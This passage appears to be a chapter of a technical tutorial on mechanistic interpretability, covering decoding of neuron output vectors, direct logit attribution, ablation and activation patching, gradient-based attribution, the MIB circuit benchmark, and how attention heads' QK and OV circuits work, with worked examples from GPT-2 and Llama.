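A neuron's output vector $v_i$ is fixed, so we can decode it once, without a prompt. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues multiply $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix to get a fixed score for every token, which the activation $n_i$ then scales. When $n_i$ is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores. One neuron in GPT-2, for example, promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

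Geva and colleagues tested whether such lists are more than chance by sampling ten output vectors per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top thirty tokens. They assigned 37% of the top tokens to a pattern in GPT-2, compared with 16% for random vectors with similar statistics, and 55% compared with 23% in WikiLM.

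They did the same with the outputs of whole MLP blocks. Not counting patterns of punctuation and very common words, only 12% of the tokens in GPT-2 and 20% in WikiLM fitted a pattern. So in these two models, single neurons were considerably easier to interpret than their sum. Still, most of the tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern that the annotators could see. Geva and colleagues think this understates the true number of concepts, because the annotators had no context and many tokens are rare words or fragments.

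The lists are also somewhat related to how a model behaves. Raising the weight of ten neurons in GPT-2 cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

Promotion seems to matter more than demotion. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues looked at the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. When an MLP moved the eventual answer into first place, these neurons gave it an average score of 1.3. When an MLP pushed the leading token down the ranking, they still gave that token 0.1 on average, so it lost its place mainly because others overtook it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports something similar for pairs of contexts in which either of two tokens could win. The components' net contribution to the losing token stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs. (Some attention heads do suppress particular tokens.)

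Two things limit what we can read off an output vector. In the gated MLPs of newer models, a negative activation reverses the vector's token ranking, so the neuron lowers the scores of the tokens at the top. Oskin found negative activations in nearly half of the components that carry a prediction in such models. A neuron's effect also depends on when it is active. In Oskin's measurements, the output vector alone narrowed what a component writes in practice to about a seventh of the vocabulary.

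### Components that work through others

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect, which reaches the output scores without passing through later components. In the toy model, the neuron in layer 1 affects the difference between the scores of "paris" and "Paris" only indirectly. Its direct contribution to that difference is zero, but without it the neuron in layer 2 would have an activation of zero, and "Paris" would score higher than "paris".

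*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* describes two ways such effects can arise. Later heads can amplify or cancel what an earlier head has written, which a trained linear correction could in principle account for. An MLP can also turn a vector unrelated to the answer into one that points towards it. This step is nonlinear, so no linear decoder of the earlier vector can predict it.

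Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found components of this kind while studying mental arithmetic. They gave Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from 2024, problems such as "42 + 20 + 15 =" with operands from 0 to 100. The model answered 99.4% correctly, each time with a single token. The researchers then applied the logit lens to the output of every head and to the stream after every MLP, and counted how often the correct sum was among the top three tokens.

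The sum becomes readable around layer 24. Only two heads consistently decode to it, head 18 in layer 28 (L28H18) and head 3 in layer 26 (L26H3). The sum is already readable before either head acts, so decoding to it doesn't show that they do the addition. Their attention patterns don't show how the model adds either, because both heads attend mainly to the marker that opens every text. No later token can influence the vector at that first position, so it contains none of the operands. The heads presumably pick up the sum from the small weight they give to other positions, such as the last position itself.

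Ranking the tokens that a head's output decodes to also leaves out the size of that output. Vectors that point in the same direction give the same ranking whatever their lengths, so a head's output can decode to the right answer but hardly affect that answer's score.

### How the operands reach the last position

Mamidanna and colleagues looked for the components that the addition depends on by blocking information from flowing between positions. They developed two techniques for this, both forms of ablation, which means removing a component's output or replacing it with an uninformative value.

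Context-aware mean ablation replaces the stream at a position with an average. At the position of "20", the average runs over many prompts that have 20 in the same place but random numbers elsewhere:

$$\tilde{h}^{(t)} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)} \left[ h^{(t)}(x') \right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $h^{(t)}(x')$ is the stream at that position when the model runs on the prompt $x'$. The average still reflects that the token is 20 and the middle term of a sum, but not that the number before it was 42. If replacing the stream with this average after the first few layers does no harm, those layers did not need to exchange any information about the particular numbers.

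Attention-based peeking controls where a position can attend in a given layer. It sets the attention scores of forbidden positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. Every position can still attend to itself and to the opening marker, because removing the marker ruins the model's performance.

Mamidanna and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of correct answers among the prompts that the full model gets right. On A + B + C, it stayed high when they replaced the stream after the first fifteen layers (0 to 14), and it collapsed when they included layer 15. They then used attention-based peeking from layer 15 upwards. Only the last position had to attend to the others, and only in layers 15 and 16. The model that remains scores as follows:

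| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 31.2% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 98.7% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 71.0% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 88.7% | 77.9% |

The low value for A − B + C may reflect the model more than the method, since the full Llama-3-8B solves only 30% of these problems.

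A restricted model might compute the answer in a way that the full model doesn't, so Mamidanna and colleagues also tested the full model. They cut the last position's attention to the other positions in one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every task, and doing it in layer 16 lowered performance on all but two. They could remove 59 of the 64 heads in these two layers and still get 98.8% accuracy on A + B + C. Three of the five remaining heads, L16H21, L15H13 and L15H3, attend to the first, second and third operand respectively. The five heads carry the numbers being added, and none of them consistently decodes to the sum.

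A model could compute A + B at the position of B and add C later. The restricted model can't do this in its first fifteen layers, yet it still gets A + B + C right. Llama-3-8B can therefore do the whole calculation at the last position, although the unrestricted model may also compute A + B earlier. It is not yet known how the layers between 16 and 24 turn the three numbers into a sum.

The finding holds for bare arithmetic and for phrasings such as "The sum of A and B is", but the restricted Llama-3-8B scored 2% or less on word problems and Python code. Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, needed seven or eight layers of transfer instead of two and reached 44% to 79% on two-number problems. The method also requires each number to be a single token. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, so Mamidanna and colleagues leave them to future work.

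### Later heads that erase earlier ones

Sometimes a component has a large direct contribution but little real influence. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a research model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in a later state $a$ of the stream with the projection ratio:

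$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

For head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2), the ratio is about 1 from when the head writes until the end of layer 1. After the attention block in layer 2, it is close to 0. Six of the eight heads in that block write in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together remove about 91% of L0H2's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from what these six heads read through their value matrices, the ratio after the block was 0.91 instead of 0.12. So most of the erasure is a response to what L0H2 wrote.

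Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that models need such clean-up because many more components write to the stream than it has dimensions. A component might write something that the next layer uses, and a later head might then erase it to free the space. Direct logit attribution does not account for this sequence. It scores L0H2 as if its output had survived to the end, and it gives the erasing heads large scores of the opposite sign. The total is still correct, but neither L0H2's score nor those of the erasing heads describe a reason for the prediction.

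Janiak and colleagues compared the scores of L0H2 and the erasing heads for the model's top two next-token candidates at every position of thirty text samples. The scores had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

The researchers also constructed prompts designed to mislead the method. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom" over "top", and L0H2 appears to contribute strongly to that prediction. But the head's contribution stayed almost the same when they gave it 300 random samples of unrelated text as input. It favours "bottom" whatever the text, so its contribution can't have come from using the cupboard sentence. Four other heads with high scores passed this test, because their contributions changed sharply with the text.

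This is one head in one very small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing many prompts with different correct answers, because spurious contributions then tend to average out. They also recommend adding activation patching to measure indirect effects.

### Counting the components behind a prediction

Large contributions of opposite sign are common in other models too, whether or not erasure causes them. Oskin trained a twelve-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and split it into 46,080 components, one for each MLP neuron and each internal coordinate of a head. The negative contributions to a predicted token typically added up to twenty times the net total. Across eighteen models, the median ratio was seven.

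Because contributions cancel so much, the number of components that "explain" a prediction depends on how we define "explain". In Oskin's model, the 53 largest positive contributions add up to 90% of the net total, but reaching 90% of the absolute total takes 23,971 components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports a related difficulty with a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. Direct logit attribution selected larger sets of components than patching did, and any cut-off was arbitrary.

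Oskin prefers the count of 53 and regards most of the remaining contributions as upkeep of the residual stream, which is debatable. If the negative contributions are twenty times the net total, the positive ones are twenty-one times the net total, and the 53 components account for only about 4% of everything that raises the token's score. Ablation provides a better argument for singling out the 53. Removing the 128 largest contributors changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 components at random changed at most 5% of predictions. However, removing the largest contributors lowered the token's score by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components partly compensated.

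Oskin also tried the reverse, keeping a few components at the position of the prediction and setting all others there to zero. For 115 of 150 predictions, a search that added missing components whose outputs feed the ones already kept found a set that still produced the same token. These sets typically had eight components. Choosing the same number of components by the size of their direct contributions preserved the token in only 7% of those 115 cases.

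## How do interventions find the heads and MLPs a subtask depends on?

In an intervention, the researcher changes one component's output while the model runs, lets all later layers respond, and measures how much the answer's score changes. This change is the component's total effect, which includes its direct effect and the indirect effect through later components that direct logit attribution misses.

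### What replaces a component's output

Ablation is the simplest intervention, but a researcher who "removes" a component has to choose a value to put in its place.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, which is often not a neutral value. Suppose a head writes the same vector of length 10 on every prompt, plus a vector of length 1 that depends on the country. Later layers learned their weights with the constant vector present. Zero ablation removes both vectors, and the damage may come almost entirely from losing the constant one. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that grade answers during training, warns that zeros by construction put a network in a state outside its normal range.

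Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. In the example, this keeps the constant 10 and blurs only the information about the country. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. But mean ablation assumes that later layers can handle the average. A neuron with an activation of 0 on half the prompts and 8 on the other half has a mean of 4, a value it never takes. The average also keeps whatever all the prompts have in common, as in the experiments on mental arithmetic.

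Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from a run on a different prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that prefer this method because the component actually produces such values. But the new value also carries information from the other prompt. If a head's output for Japan replaces its output for France, the model loses evidence for "paris" and also gains evidence for "tokyo". The result therefore depends on which prompt is used, so researchers average over many prompts.

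### Activation patching step by step

Resampling becomes much more informative when the researcher picks the second prompt deliberately. This is activation patching, the method behind the experiments on output language and script described earlier. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the outputs of its components.
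2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the scores of the possible answers.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored one from the clean run. Everything after that component runs as usual.

The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The restored fraction is

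$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{4 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6$$

This one output closes 60% of the gap between the two prompts. A component that makes no difference scores 0, and one that works against the correct answer scores below 0. The scores need not add up to 1, because if one component acts entirely through another, both can score 1.

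Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of the logit difference can miss components. Zhang and Nanda show this with indirect object identification, a task in which a model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The smallest GPT-2 has two heads that noticeably lower the score of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the probability of the original answer in the corrupted run was only 0.03. No patch could lower it by more than that, and one of the two heads went undetected, although the logit difference revealed both.

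The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some earlier work added random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of replacing the words. For facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, noise produced a clear peak in the effects of GPT-2 XL's MLPs around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when words were swapped instead. Zhang and Nanda found peaks two to five times as high with noise, and they suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation. In the task with John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they gave the two names nearly equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. With swapped words, these heads behaved as before, except that the two names exchanged roles. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words wherever a suitable substitute exists.

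### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The three runs above put clean activations into a corrupted run, a method many papers call denoising. If the answer comes back, the patched activation was sufficient to restore it. Noising does the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run. If the model then loses the answer, the original activation was necessary for it.

The two directions can pick out different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda demonstrate with a later component C that depends on two earlier ones, A and B:

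| C works if it has | Clean into corrupted | Corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | neither A nor B alone restores the answer | A or B alone breaks it |
| either A or B | A or B alone restores the answer | neither alone breaks it |

In one imaginary example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the two words together raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head supplies "Nobel" but leaves the second word wrong.

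A head or MLP is "sufficient" or "necessary" only relative to the pair of prompts used. For example, a head can restore "Paris" in a sentence about the Colosseum because the rest of the model is already set up to output a city.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a test for a whole set of components. The researcher keeps the set's activations from a clean run and replaces those of every other component with activations from a corrupted run. If the model still gives the same answer, the set is enough to produce it, at least for prompts that vary in the ways the clean and corrupted prompts do.

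### Prompt pairs that isolate a subtask

Patching can only locate the processing of what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variations on "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" shows where the model selects which fact to retrieve.

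The same idea can separate the subtasks of the running example, where a model has to name a country's capital in lower case. The following pairs are an illustration, not a reported experiment:

| Subtask | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Italy → rome, Spain → madrid, France → | Italy → rome, Spain → madrid, Japan → | "paris" minus "tokyo" |
| Case | Italy → rome, Spain → madrid, France → | Italy → Rome, Spain → Madrid, France → | "paris" minus "Paris" |

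Both prompts in the first pair require lower case, so a component that only sets the case writes much the same output in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Both prompts in the second pair are about France, so patching a component that only retrieves the capital has little effect there. A head that restores 0.6 of the difference in the first pair and none in the second would belong to the capital step. A late neuron that directly promotes the finished word "paris" could restore part of the difference in both pairs.

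The first pair also picks up components that don't retrieve the capital. France and Japan differ from the first layer onwards, so any component that handles the country's name can show an effect before the model has found a capital. A third pair would help, in which the researcher keeps France but changes the examples from capitals to languages ("Italy → italian"), which makes the correct answer "french". Components that respond to this change help determine which fact the model retrieves.

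In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on a real model, the choice of pair affected which heads patching found. When they changed the second "John" in the sentence about the office, patching found only one of the three heads known to copy the correct name to the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" mainly traces how the model identifies the repeated name, while changing the first two names traces the names themselves.

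Good prompt pairs take work to build because both prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions match, and even "Rome" and "rome" may well split differently. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding circuits (the components and connections that carry out a task), calls building such pairs the practical bottleneck that has largely confined the search to a few standard tasks. Researchers can also intervene without prompt pairs. For instance, context masking blocks access to the example pairs within a prompt from a chosen layer upwards, but it only locates a depth, not a particular component.

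### Components that only carry a result

Suppose an MLP in layer 10 retrieves "Paris" at the position of "France", and a head in layer 16 copies it to the end of the prompt. If we patch activations from the France prompt into the Japan prompt, the MLP and the head may each restore the whole difference in output. The head scores highly because its clean output already depends on what the MLP retrieved. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patched component's output is computed from clean versions of everything in the layers before it. A high restored fraction therefore shows that information about the capital passes through a component, but not that the component retrieved it.

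Path patching separates the two by letting a change reach only one later component. Suppose we want to know what component B receives from component A. Let $x_B$ be the stream that B reads, $c_A$ what A wrote in this run, and $c_A'$ what A wrote on the other prompt. Because the stream is a sum, we can give B the input

$$x_B' = x_B - c_A + c_A'$$

and leave the inputs of all other components as they were. B then computes a new output, and we measure what that does to the answer. If we make the same swap only in the final stream, we get A's direct effect.

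The two-layer model that turns "France" into "paris" shows the difference. Its active neuron in layer 1 adds $(3, 0)$, and the model ends with $(3, 2)$. For simplicity, take zero as the replacement value, leave out the final normalisation and keep all other outputs fixed unless the table says otherwise:

| Layer-1 neuron's output removed from | "paris" minus "Paris" | "paris" minus "France" |
|---|---|---|
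| nothing | 4 | 8 |
| the final stream only | 4 | 2 |
| the input of the layer-2 neuron only | −2 | 5 |

The middle column matches the neuron's direct contribution of zero to the choice between "paris" and "Paris". Its influence against "France" is mostly direct.

In the example with layers 10 and 16, we would run the Japan prompt and give the head the MLP's clean output, leaving everything else it reads unchanged. If this restores most of what patching the head itself restored, the head was passing on something the MLP wrote. We can then test where the MLP gets its input in the same way. If the embedding of "France" is enough, the MLP could not have received the capital from an earlier component.

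But path patching doesn't show what information travels along the paths it finds. It would show that the difference between France and Japan reaches the MLP and then the head, but not whether it travels as the country or as the capital. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge this gap and suggest using further prompt pairs that change one input at a time. Decoding also helps, because if the stream decodes to "France" before the MLP and the MLP's output decodes to "Paris", the MLP probably produces the capital.

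Path patching also shows whether component B is a relay or an amplifier for component A. If B is a relay, A's information reaches the output only through B. If B is an amplifier, A also writes to the output directly, and B boosts or dampens that signal. Ordinary patching doesn't distinguish the two, because A and B both affect the answer in either case.

The drawback of exact path patching is that it needs a separate run for each possible connection between an earlier and a later component, for every pair of prompts. The smallest GPT-2, with 144 heads and 12 MLPs, has more than 11,000 such connections.

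### Estimating patches from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects at once. Let $m$ be the logit difference, $a$ a component's output in the current run and $a'$ its output on the other prompt. The gradient $\partial m / \partial a$ states how fast $m$ changes with each number in $a$. If that rate stayed constant, the patch would change $m$ by

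$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Running the model once on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass, as in training, gives every gradient. For a connection, the researcher uses the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input.

The estimate fails when the rate changes between $a$ and $a'$. Suppose the logit difference $m$ depends on a single number $x$ through a rectifier, $m = \max(0, x)$, and the patch moves $x$ from −1 to 3. The logit difference rises by 3, but the rectifier is flat at −1, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. If the patch instead moves $x$ from 3 to −1, the estimate is −4 and the true change is −3. The estimate can fail similarly for attention when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, because a small change in its scores has hardly any effect but a large one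 could shift the weight entirely to another position.

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values:

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{z=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_z}$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_Z$ lie on the line from $a$ to $a'$. In the rectifier example, we can divide the interval from −1 to 3 into four equal steps and take the gradients at their midpoints, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The gradients are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so their average is 0.75. Multiplying this by the distance from −1 to 3, which is 4, gives the correct value of 3.

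One version moves each component's own activation along this line. The researcher has to do this separately for every layer, so five steps in a 32-layer model take about 160 runs. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues proposed a version that needs fewer runs. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, the researcher moves only the token embeddings from one prompt to the other and lets the model compute the activations in between, so five steps take about five runs. But this version introduces a new approximation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, which is accurate only if the activation changes fairly evenly along the way.

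Arora and colleagues use RelP, a method that needs a single backward pass. For a given prompt, it holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each MLP's nonlinearity fixed, and takes the gradient of this simplified model. They tested it on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The secretaries near the cars" calls for "have" and not "has". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to keep the logit difference almost intact when they replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. RelP beat integrated gradients, which used ten backward passes, in nearly every setting. It also worked without paired prompts, using zero as the comparison value.

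### How the methods rank

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on equal terms. Its four tasks are the one with John and Mary, two-number arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all from 2024 or earlier.

Each method ranks the connections between components by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to all of them, and gives every other connection its value from a corrupted prompt. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference that the kept circuit $C$ achieves, $m(N)$ that of the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ that of a model with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

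$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

This has the same form as the restored fraction. MIB turns the values for all sizes into two scores. With $C_k$ for the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections, they are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits depart from the full model in either direction, so 0 is best. These are some of the CMD results:

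| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Llama | Harder science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
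| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

(A learned mask is a set of on-off weights for the connections, trained to keep the model's behaviour with as few of them as possible.)

Mueller and colleagues conclude that Hanna and colleagues' version does best on average over both scores. On CMD alone, no gradient method in the table is consistently best, and plain attribution patching is the best of them on both Llama tasks.

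Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, although it measures the effects that the other methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that it tests each connection separately, while removing many together can have a different effect. In a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true connections lower than a random ranking did. The gradient methods did much better on that model, although they also treat effects as separate, so testing connections separately can't be the whole explanation.

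CMD weights all circuit sizes from 0 to 100% of connections equally, so circuits with fewer than 10% get only a tenth of the weight. A method can therefore score well even if its smallest circuits, the ones a researcher could hope to understand, reproduce little of the behaviour. Rankings of neurons scored poorly, but MIB counts each neuron as a share of all the connections that leave its component, which makes these circuits look large. A high CPR doesn't mean that a circuit copies the model faithfully, because circuits can score higher than the full model by leaving out components that work against the correct answer. On the name task in Gemma-2, Hanna and colleagues' version reached 3.20, more than three times the value for a circuit that matched the full model at every size.

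The replacement value also affects the ranking. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with replacement values from corrupted prompts and 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark's test also uses corrupted prompts. *CircuitKIT* reports that changing the ablation can reverse the order of the methods.

Newer entries have improved some of the results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the rankings of several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for Hanna and colleagues' version. Another scored connections on repeated samples of the data and discarded those whose effect changed sign between samples. This lowered CMD on the name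 task to between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, but on the colour questions in Llama the method's CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching.

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on MIB with Llama 3.1 only. The average scores were close, although they call RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP and plain attribution patching both averaged 0.08, where lower is better, and Hanna and colleagues' version averaged 0.10. RelP's clearest gain was on the harder science questions, where it scored 0.15 against 0.18 for attribution patching.

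### Recall and reasoning in one model

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, applied interventions to a broader division than that between two subtasks. They asked whether a model uses different components to recall facts and to reason in several steps, and they set out five hypotheses:

- Some layers matter more for recall, and deeper ones matter more for reasoning.
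- Individual heads differ in their effect on the two kinds of task.
- Some neurons are active mainly in one of them.
- The pattern holds across model families.
- Disabling the recall components harms only recall, and disabling the reasoning components harms only reasoning.

The data were 60 prompts, half testing recall and half testing reasoning. A typical recall question was "What is the capital of France?". A reasoning question might give the capital and the continent of France and ask which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning prompts came from linguistics olympiads and required the model to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences.

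Fartale and colleagues recorded activations at the last token in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared the two kinds of prompt on measures such as the size of the MLP outputs and how widely each head spread its attention. They found significant differences between the two in 74% of the model's heads. They classed 239 heads as specialised for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 as mixed. About a third of the MLP neurons also passed their test, with clusters around layers 4 and 22.

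These comparisons are correlational, so the ablations carry the causal claim. Fartale and colleagues set the specialised layers, heads and neurons to zero or replaced their activations, with these changes in accuracy:

| Disabled components | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This pattern fits the fifth hypothesis, because each ablation harms one kind of task and spares the other. But the sample is very small. If the figures are percentage points on 30 questions, each large drop is only four or five questions, and each small drop is less than one question.

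The evidence for the other claims is weaker. The paper gives no support for the fourth hypothesis. Its abstract reports the same pattern in the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the experimental setup names only the one Qwen model, and the conclusion leaves LLaMA and Mistral to future work. The first hypothesis conflicts with the paper's own results. The text assigns recall to layers 0 to 6 and reasoning to layers 17 to 27, but the list of consistently specialised layers has only 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and its fifteen recall layers include 17, 19 and 25.

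The prompts also differ in more than recall and reasoning. A Chickasaw puzzle contains unfamiliar words and a list of translations, and a component that responds to either would look like a reasoning component. The synthetic questions are better matched because both versions use the same fact. However, the reasoning version states the facts it needs, and a model that has memorized that Paris is in Europe can answer without them. Patching between prompts that differ in a single step would test the division between recall and reasoning more directly. It could also link the effect to particular heads, which is impossible when layers, heads and neurons are disabled together.

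## How can the work of an attention head be explained?

Interventions can establish that a model's answer depends on a particular head. To explain the head, we also need to know why it attends to certain positions and how it turns the information there into output. Elhage and colleagues showed that a different matrix product governs each, so researchers can study them separately.

### The QK and OV circuits

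The attention score of a position $t'$, seen from position $t$, depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

$$s_{t,t'} = (W_Q h^{(t)}) \cdot (W_K h^{(t')}) = h^{(t)\top}\, W_{QK}\, h^{(t')}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Likewise, the head's output at $t$ depends on the value and output matrices only through theirs:

$$\sum_{t' \le t} a_{t,t'}\, W_{OV}\, h^{(t')}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

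The first product, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes for each position it attends to. With the attention weights $a_{t,t'}$ held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

Both matrices act on vectors, but we can describe their effects in terms of tokens. If $W_E$ holds the embeddings as columns, then $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of attending to each token on the output score of every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers search for the largest ones or compute summaries. The diagonal of the OV table shows how attending to a token changes that token's own output score. Heads with mostly positive diagonals copy the tokens they attend to. In a one-layer model without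 MLPs, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads to be copying heads, using a related measure based on eigenvalues.

The split between the two circuits also explains some mistakes. Suppose one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit raises both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The head must therefore wrongly raise "bay" after "keep … in" as well. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

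In deeper models, the token tables are only approximations, because the residual stream that later heads read at each position contains much more than the token's embedding.

### How one head feeds another

Part of what a later head reads is the output of earlier heads. If an earlier head has written a vector $c$ into the stream, a later head can pick it up through any of its three inputs:

| Input of the later head | Where $c$ stands | What $c$ adds |
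|---|---|---|
| Query | the position that attends | $c^\top W_{QK}\, h^{(t')}$ to the score of each position $t'$ |
| Key | a position it can attend to | $h^{(t)\top} W_{QK}\, c$ to that position's score |
| Value | a position it attends to | $a_{t,t'} W_{OV}\, c$ to the head's output |

A later head can read an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition changes what information it moves, and the two heads together act much like a single head whose OV matrix is the product of theirs. For example, the heads in GELU-4L that erase an earlier head's output respond to it through their values.

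Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, depend on K-composition. If "John went" has occurred and "John" appears again, they raise the score of "went". This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head attends from "went" to the "John" before it, and writes at the position of "went" that the preceding word was "John". When "John" appears again, the induction head's query matches that record in the key at "went", so the head attends there and copies "went" to the output. This also works on sequences of random tokens, where pairs seen in training don't help predict the next token.

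### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these ideas to explain how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. In their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" calls for "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. (The task is still in use as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it also counts words other than the two names as errors.)

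Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They took the replacement values from versions of the same sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, contribute most to the score of "Mary". They put an average of 0.59 of their attention from the last position on the correct name. To test whether they copy, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and decoded the result. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. So a name mover's OV circuit would copy "John" just as readily, and the model's choice between the names depends on where the head attends.

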